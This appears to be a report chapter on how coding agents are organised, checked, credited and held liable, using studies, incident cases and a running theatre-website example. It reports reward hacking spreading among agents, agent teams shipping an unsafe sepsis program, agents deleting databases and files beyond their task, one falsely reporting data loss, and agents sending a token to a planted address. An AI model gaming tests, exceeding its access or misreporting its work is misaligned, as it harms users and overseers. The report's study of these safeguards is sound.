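A team of agents can fail even if each member does its own part well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight coders), all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

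The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 14 patients would cost an average of $990 per patient, and treating 15 would cost $1,025. A program within the budget could therefore catch at most half of the cases, so the agents had to choose which requirement to miss.

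The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

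The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Accounting for these three differences statistically shrank the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. This explanation fitted the recommender less well.

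Srinivasan and colleagues tried some obvious remedies that did not work reliably. They had reviewers approve each part, told the reviewers to consider safety, and told every coder that it was responsible for the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases. Appointing one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure that the complete program was safe and could change any file to fix it.

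The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. In the sepsis task, teams with both caught a share of cases 32 percentage points higher than the ordinary team did. The gain was 26 points with the lead alone and 15 with the specification alone. In the recommender task, the combination brought four of the five models to within a few points of a single agent. The researchers tested only Claude models.

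Ana could use the same arrangement if one agent worked on the theatre's emails and another on its text messages. A third agent would book a ticket, check the times in both messages against the theatre's schedule, and have permission to correct the email or text-message program.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that can see one another's work may also copy bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

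When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested.

When one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without any example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. Teams that promise in AGENTS.md to merge anything that passes the tests may encourage the same behaviour.

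Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where it still showed other agents a way to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw one of the cheats there, 59 cheated too.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may be less resistant, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

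Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when it showed that one had. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six others, warnings kept cheating on the first problem at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. No agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread of cheating also depends on the task.

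Starting a fresh agent for each task also helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which seems sensible, but the experiments did not test this.

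### Which safeguard fits which failure?

Narrower access would probably have prevented the damage at Replit and PocketOS and the loss of the 48,218 files, even with nobody watching. It would not have helped with the misread rule, the sepsis program or the copied cheats, because those agents did their damage in files they were supposed to edit.

| Failure | Safeguard most likely to have stopped it | What was not enough, or might not have been |
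|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | Permission to reach only the development database | A freeze that the agent could ignore |
| Replit's agent wrongly said that the data was lost | A better report, with the output of an attempted restoration | The agent's statement alone |
| Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's storage | A token that could only manage web addresses; the off-site backup limited the loss | Approval of a command that did not name the database |
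| Claude Code deleted 48,218 working files | A sandbox that contained only the test copies; a backup elsewhere would have limited the loss | Git history on the same disk |
| Agents sent a token to a planted address | Permission to connect only to listed sites | Agents noticing that the request was suspicious |
| Codex added a requirement that nobody had asked for | A person's approval after the first step, when the report mentioned it | Tests that Codex wrote itself |
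| A team's program missed patients with sepsis | A safety lead that tested the whole program and could change any part | Separate reviews of each part |
| Agents copied a teammate's cheat | Approval only after hidden tests | Rejecting the cheat but leaving it in the shared record |

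## How does the developer's work change?

A developer has to set up most of these safeguards before the agent starts, by limiting the token's permissions, writing the hidden tests or drawing up the safety specification. As agents write more of the code, developers spend more of the working day on this preparation and on checking the results.

### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and agents divided the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The study left out non-interactive use,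 where people probably make even fewer of the execution decisions.

Suppose the theatre wants to let customers exchange a ticket for another performance. If Ana wrote the code herself, she would run into questions as she worked, such as what happens when the new seat costs less. An agent may settle such questions without asking, so she needs to answer them beforehand in a specification. She also writes acceptance tests, which check whether the finished feature does what the theatre wants. In one, a customer who used a £10 voucher on a £40 seat exchanges that seat for a £50 one and pays £10 more.

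She then splits the job among three agents. One writes the exchange rules and the payment code, and the other two each design a version of the page so she can choose between them. Finally, she reviews the work and decides when to release it to customers.

Preparing the environment can take longer than any of this. In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI engineer Lopopolo (2026) describes a team that began building an internal product in August 2025 and wrote none of the code by hand. Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. When it failed, the engineers identified what it was missing and had Codex build it. For instance, they let each agent start its own copy of the product and read that copy's logs.

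The team also tried putting all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. The file left less room in the agents' context for the task and soon went out of date, so the team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. The engineers also had to add to the repository anything they had agreed only in a chat or kept in their heads, because the agents could not access it otherwise.

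Small faults in the environment also cause more disruption. One developer can work around a test that sometimes fails for no reason, but Truell notes that at large scale such a test interrupts every agent's run.

### Two kinds of working day

The fullest accounts of the change come from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One said that when you debug a hard problem by hand, you read documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but you build up a picture of how the system works as you do. Another missed putting on some music and getting "in the zone".

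Supervising agents makes the day more fragmented. Some of the engineers always had several copies of Claude running. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job, and another sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues. On Lopopolo's team, an engineer describes a task and Codex may work on it for more than six hours, often overnight. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day.

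Working with agents can also be disorienting. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

In the August 2025 study, people mostly delegated work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept design decisions for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. The amount they can delegate has probably grown a lot since then. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

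A survey from outside the AI companies, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), found similar changes in how the work feels. Its 48 respondents, 33 of them software engineers, rated 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once without. With AI, they reported more task switching, less deep focus, less use of documentation and debuggers, and less talk with colleagues about technical problems. They also felt less in control of the code. People with at least five years' experience reported larger differences.

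The respondents also said they broke problems down less when they used AI, whereas Lopopolo and Truell both describe breaking problems down as a central part of the new job. Perhaps many developers hand over the whole problem, while teams that run many agents have learned to divide it. The survey was small, recruited volunteers online and at one university, and relied on people's memory of working without AI, so it can't settle the question.

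### Do developers get more done?

In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed too much since then for the slowdown to apply to current ones, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

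METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

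A few such tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

But without AI, the developer might never have done the two 20-hour tasks. In that case, AI would have added two pieces of work rather than saved 36 hours, and the benefit would depend on how useful that work was. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value in a separate survey in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording.

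Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Counts of finished work don't rely on people's memory, but they measure only quantity. The table compares what people reported with what researchers or the company measured.

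| Study | Self-reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | 20% faster | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 50% more productive | 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 4 times the output | 8 times as much merged code per engineer per day as in 2024 |

At Anthropic the measured increases are larger than the reported ones, and the company says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what it might mean for the output of researchers who also spend time on other things. His simplest model, a standard one in economics, is:

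research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output.

Agents may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up important code less than unimportant code, his estimate of the gain in output drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

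Some of the extra code is barely useful, such as a tool Kwa mentions that a colleague had for drawing a diagram of all the tasks in a project. But other work that people would not have done by hand is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years.

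Epoch AI, a research group, tried to measure the amount of work rather than the lines of code. It had three language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only two of 101 days. The models' estimates also differed widely, and Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved.

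AI probably helps experienced developers get more done in 2026. But claims that it at least triples their output are based on self-reports or counts of code, and neither is a good measure of useful work.

### Losing skills, or never gaining them

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The operator's skill fades because they rarely practise the job, yet the failures they must handle are unusual and take more skill than the routine work did. The first supervisors had at least done the job by hand, which their successors never have. A very reliable machine may therefore need a particularly well-trained operator.

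Ana has worked on the ticket website's code, so she knows that it stores times in universal time. A developer who joins after agents have taken over such bugs may not need this knowledge until an agent can't fix one. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on it.

The comparison with a plant has limits because an operator may have minutes to act, whereas a developer can often spend a day studying the code and ask an agent to explain it. The problem is more serious when the website is down and customers are waiting at the theatre.

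In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help affects learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

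Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
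| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations learned much more and took little extra time. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

The assistant in this trial was a chatbot, while *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent. In that study, 54 computer science students programmed a board game for a website. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Neither group knew they would later be asked questions about their own code.

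The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less, despite the agent's summaries and the chance to review every diff. Those who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. Beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students, so a teacher or employer could not have told them apart by the result.

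All the students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first version was equally good, the agent users did worse. Most students preferred the agent anyway, because it was quick and easy.

Research on other kinds of practice suggests the same. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked AI for help did worse once they no longer had it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their online records with whether they qualified for contests that ban AI. The patterns fit the idea that people who use AI to help them practise qualify, while those who use it instead of practising do not.

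These studies are better evidence about learning than about forgetting, because neither programming experiment followed experienced developers for months to see whether they lost skills they already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and it explains why this is hard to determine. Controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while usage data covers millions of people but mostly shows them using skills they already have.

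Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without AI to stay in practice. Others are less worried. One admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed, and another doubted that programming would ever go back to how it was. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that agents should help developers keep learning. In the meantime, a developer can ask an agent to explain its code before accepting it.

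### Do people still have to read the code?

Cursor expects agents to take over most of the development process. Nelle and Robbins call the goal "self-driving codebases", in which agents merge pull requests, manage releases and monitor the live software. In early 2026, cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged. Truell predicted that such agents would do the vast majority of development work within a year.

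Lopopolo's team already works without reading all of its code. In five months, its engineers, three at first and later seven, had Codex write about a million lines of code. Human review of pull requests was optional, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. Lopopolo estimates that building the product by hand would have taken ten times as long.

The team could hardly have read it all. A million lines over about 105 working days is roughly 1,400 lines per engineer per day with seven engineers, or 3,200 with three. If a careful reader manages 400 lines an hour, each engineer would have had to read for about three and a half hours a day on a team of seven, or eight hours a day on a team of three.

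The product has hundreds of users inside OpenAI, so this way of working can produce useful software. But the team started with an empty repository, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the structure will hold up over the years. Cursor's demonstration is weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of agents had built a web browser in a week without human help, and that Truell said it "kind of works". That is impressive for a browser nobody depends on, but it wouldn't be good enough for a theatre's ticketing system.

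A second group of developers focuses on automatic checks around the agent. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) calls the tools and practices that keep agents in check a "harness". Lopopolo's team, for example, divided its code into fixed layers and wrote programs that reject any forbidden connection between them. The error messages include instructions for the agent on fixing the problem.

Such checks can save a lot of work. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. It then wrote its standards down as rules and had agents regularly check for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

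Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, likes the approach but points out that all these measures keep the code tidy and easy to maintain, and she found nothing in OpenAI's account about verifying that the product does what it should. She also notes that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code, and that adding a harness to an old, untidy code base may not be worth the effort. She thinks a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most and need not remove them from the process.

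In a rare measurement of how much an automatic check can catch, Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the check is useful, but it would have missed most of them too.

Lopopolo's team merges with few blocking checks because agents can correct mistakes quickly. He concedes that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly. Even a fast team can work this way only where it can undo mistakes, so it can't do so for code that emails customers.

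Other developers think a person must understand whatever the team merges. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, describes engineers who work faster with agents while people remain "fully accountable for every line that ships". The practical reason is that someone has to be able to explain the code, extend it and repair it when an agent can't. Balepur and colleagues found that students who understood their code better also extended it better, which supports this argument. But the same experiment shows that a chance to review every diff does not guarantee understanding, so requiring someone to read each change may achieve less than supporters hope.

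Some of Anthropic's staff compare agents to earlier advances in programming. Developers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but tools now do this, and most developers no longer need to know how it works. Those tools follow fixed rules, whereas an agent has to guess what an English request leaves out. A developer who doesn't read the code needs another way to find out what the agent guessed.

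Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions suggests that knowledge of the problem can matter more than knowledge of code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time by the study's strictest measure, and people in other jobs 29%. Expertise in the task made a larger difference. Novices succeeded in 15% of all their sessions, while people at intermediate level or above succeeded in 28% to 33%. But a session counted as a success if a language model judged that it had met its goal and the log contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's approval. Unnoticed faults, which reading the code is meant to find, would not have lowered these success rates.

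Developers therefore have the most reason to read code where a hidden fault would be expensive or impossible to undo, as in the theatre's payment code. For the ticket exchange, Ana should at least know the rules well enough to test the awkward cases herself. It would also help her to fix a payment bug by hand occasionally, because her review of that code is only useful while she still understands how it works.

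## Who answers for code that an agent wrote?

Suppose the theatre's ticket exchange goes live with a fault that Ana missed. For a month it pays out the value of used vouchers in cash, and the theatre loses £20,000. An agent may have written the faulty line, and a colleague may have approved it. So it helps to ask separately who is recorded as the author, who had to approve the change, and who pays for the loss.

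### What the records show about authorship

Every Git commit contains an author's name and email address. Git copies them from the settings of the computer that makes the commit and does not check them. If an agent works on a developer's laptop, its commits will normally carry the developer's name.

A commit signature is harder to fake because software computes it from the commit's contents and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the commit has not changed since it was signed. But the signature only proves that someone or something with access to the private key made it. An agent on Ana's laptop might be able to sign commits she has never read.

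Teams can also add lines of plain text to the end of a commit message. Claude Code by default adds one that names Claude as a co-author, although users can turn this off. GitHub's Copilot agent does the reverse, with Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author. A message for Ana's time fix might look like this:

```text
Use the performance date to convert start times

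Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana <ana@theatre.example>
```

Contributors to projects such as the Linux kernel use a `Signed-off-by` line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The line is not a cryptographic signature.

The Linux kernel's experience with `Assisted-by` shows that voluntary labels are unreliable. In early 2026, *AI Coding Assistants*, a page of the kernel's official rules, asked contributors to name the agent and model version. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing these with "LLM" because the names advertised companies' products and added little information. Another developer wanted to drop the label altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in *Documentation* (as greg k-h) that he reviewed a patch differently if a language model had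 helped with it.

On 8 October about 30 leading kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the AI disclosure label, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Only about 10% of the changes in the latest development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried it. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal too. By November the published rules no longer included the requirement.

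Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This helps the reviewer but is less useful to someone investigating a fault two years later, because the cover letter is usually in the mailing list's archive and not in the code's history. During the original debate in 2025, LWN, a Linux news site, reported that one developer had come to favour labels because they would let the kernel's developers find every patch made with a particular tool if it turned out to be faulty.

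The label for AI-assisted patches did not let people readily tell whether AI-generated code had introduced a defect, though LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that nobody will now be able to do so. If AI helped with half of all patches, for example, about 44% of unlabeled patches would still have been AI-assisted.

The post also raises a copyright problem. A US federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that only a person can be the author of a copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office lets applicants claim the parts they created themselves and expects them to identify the AI-generated parts. Decades of human-written kernel code remain protected, so LPAR goes too far in concluding that nobody could enforce the kernel's licence without labels. A start-up whose agents wrote nearly all its code could have more trouble proving what it owns.

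Even an accurate label would show only that AI had helped. To find out why the ticket exchange paid out cash, an investigator would want the session log, which shows what Ana asked for, whether the agent had read the voucher rules, and what its tests covered. Ana's team should keep the logs for as long as the code is in use, and record in each pull request who assigned the task, which model did it, and where the log is.

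### Who has to approve

On GitHub, a repository's administrators can require one or more approvals before anyone merges a pull request, and authors cannot approve their own. Copilot is the author of the pull requests it opens, so under this rule a developer could ask Copilot for a change and then approve it herself.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for a pull request, that developer's approval does not count towards the required number, and someone else must approve it. This protection exists only where the repository requires approvals. It also depends on GitHub being able to identify who gave the agent its task, which may not be possible if another company's agent opens the pull request from its own account.

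A second rule protects the team's passwords. Continuous integration runs whatever code is in the pull request, often on a machine with access to secrets, so a malicious or careless change could leak them before a reviewer reads it. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, and the automated checks don't run until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". This slows the agent down because it can't find out whether those checks pass, so in March GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced an option for administrators to let them run without approval.

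GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an approval from Copilot's reviewer can count towards a pull request's required approvals. The feature is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to particular files, and any new commit cancels the approval. Ana's team could allow it for the theatre's press pages and still require human approval for the payment code.

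A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. The September announcement leaves open whether Copilot's approval can count as a required approval on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, a repository that requires one approval might accept a change that no person has read.

Some developers want automated approval for minor changes that agents wrote. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user had set up an automation to approve low-risk changes, but it couldn't approve pull requests that other Cursor automations had opened. The user considered creating a separate GitHub identity for the approvals. In another thread, *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, someone replied that Cursor's Approval Agent should now approve a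 cloud agent's pull request if Bugbot, Cursor's automatic reviewer, has finished without reporting any issues.

Approving a change from a second account satisfies GitHub's rule, but the review isn't independent if the same model writes and approves the change. If the change turns out to be harmful, there is also no person to ask why they approved it.

### What open-source projects require of contributors

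Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules on AI in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found them in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged or banned them. About half required contributors to disclose AI use, often only if it was "significant" or "substantial", without defining those terms, and 74% required a person to oversee the contribution.

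Under the Linux kernel's current rules, the person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, check that its licence is compatible, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An agent must not add a sign-off, because only a person can legally certify the code's origin. An agent that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, must disclose anything it could not test and "must never send anything itself".

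Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks developers should understand the code they submit, whatever tools they use. When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued for keeping clear expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers too and write in assembler. The comparison is a fair argument against judging code by the tool used to write it, but a weaker one against disclosing that an agent was used, because a compiler translates code by fixed rules, while an agent may guess what the developer meant. A reviewer who knows an agent was involved can look for wrong guesses.

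In the kernel's discussion, *coding-assistants*, one participant pointed out that maintainers can't prove AI use when a contributor denies it, so a strict disclosure rule mainly penalises honest people. Another replied that lying has consequences too, since kernel developers depend on trust and would examine a deceptive contributor's later work more closely.

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has rules that aim mainly to protect reviewers' time. It adopted them after a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors must read everything the model produced before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. The contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". A change should be worth more to the project than the time reviewers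 spend checking it.

LLVM's policy therefore bans agents that post or act in the project's spaces without human approval. It also bans using AI on bugs labelled as good first issues, which the project leaves for newcomers to learn from. LLVM still asks contributors to label substantial AI-generated content, to help reviewers and not to track which code came from a model. As a good example, the policy links to a pull request with a machine-checked proof, which saves the reviewer much of the work.

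Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, makes it "expressly forbidden" to contribute content created with the assistance of AI language tools. Its *AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, ethics and quality as reasons. The ban doesn't cover programs that other projects wrote with AI and Gentoo only distributes, so Gentoo's users may still run plenty of agent-written code. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes AI-generated code to be "tainted" and requires written permission before anyone contributes it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*.

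The copyright concern is that a model may reproduce code from its training data without naming the source, so the person who signs off on a contribution may not know whether they have the right to submit it. A developer of QEMU, a program that imitates other computers' hardware, argued in *docs*, a policy proposed in 2025, that no contributor could credibly certify that they have that right for AI-generated code. QEMU banned such code but had relaxed the ban by the end of May 2026 (*QEMU relaxes policy on AI-generated contributions*). The Linux kernel project accepts the same risk and makes the person who signs off responsible for it.

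The Zig programming language project bans AI contributions for a different reason, which would apply even if the code were perfect. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation compares reviewing a newcomer's work to a bet in poker. Reviewers spend time on a first contribution because the person may become a trusted colleague. *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy* quotes him as saying, "you bet on the contributor, not on the contents of their first PR." If a model wrote the code, the reviewer's advice may teach the contributor very little.

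The ban may keep useful changes out of Zig. Willison (2026) reported that Bun, a company that maintains its own version of Zig, had made one of its builds four times faster but did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig developer replied that the project would have refused the change anyway because it affected the design of the language.

Cro's argument is convincing for a small project that depends on training new maintainers. It hardly applies to Ana's team, whose four members already know one another and are paid to keep the website running. The most useful of these rules for them is LLVM's requirement that contributors read the agent's work before asking a colleague to read it.

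### What the makers' terms leave to the user

Companies that make coding agents expect users to check the agents' work, as OpenAI did when it launched Codex. GitHub tells users to review Copilot's pull requests as thoroughly as any other, and to take particular care with changes to the files that control automated checks. These instructions are hard to reconcile with the companies' advertising, which presents agents as a way to get more done with less reading.

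Contracts usually leave most of the financial risk with the user as well. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's general terms for individuals outside Europe required users to evaluate the output and have a person review it where appropriate. It capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and the fees for the previous 12 months. Under those terms, a subscriber who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much damage the agent caused. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and consumer law may override such limits.

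Copyright is an exception. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the output, provided they kept the built-in filters on. That promise might help the theatre if an agent copied somebody's code, but not if the agent's original code paid out £20,000 by mistake.

### What the law says

No court seems to have published a decision on who must pay for damage caused by code that an agent wrote. Until one does, the ordinary rules of contract and negligence apply. If the exchange wrongly charged a customer, the customer could demand the money back from the theatre, which sold the ticket. If the theatre had hired an outside company to build the exchange, it could try to recover its loss under their contract. Employers are normally liable for mistakes that employees make at work, so customers would rarely have reason to pursue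 Ana.

Courts are unlikely to accept that the software alone was responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned advice rather than code, but the same reasoning would apply naturally to a faulty ticket exchange.

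California has written a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm had another cause, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. Ana's employer could not use the defense that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the agent's maker was partly at fault.

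The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Manufacturers are liable for some kinds of damage from a defective product even if they were not careless, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

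Suppose a company sells an app that controls home heaters, and a line of code that an agent wrote makes one overheat and burn its owner. The company is the manufacturer, no matter who or what wrote the line. It could escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover, but not because its staff had no time to read the diff. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include session logs, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

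A coding agent is itself software, so its maker could also be liable under the directive. If a defective agent deleted someone's family photos, that person might have a claim, and the maker's terms could not exclude it. But the directive's preamble does not count mere source code as a product, so the agent's diff would probably not be one, though the finished heater app would.

Most of the losses in this report would fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. PocketOS could not have used it to claim against Cursor for its lost booking records, and it would not cover the theatre's £20,000 loss. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The volunteer who maintains the time-zone package is therefore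 not liable under it, but a company that builds the package into a product it sells is responsible for that product.

### Can a person answer for work they could not check?

All of these rules name a responsible person or company, but naming someone does not enable them to check the work. Suppose Ana's manager expects her to approve 20 pull requests a day, each with 400 changed lines. Reading them carefully, at 400 lines an hour, would take 20 hours. She approves them all, and one contains the voucher fault. It seems unfair to blame her for missing something she had no time to find.

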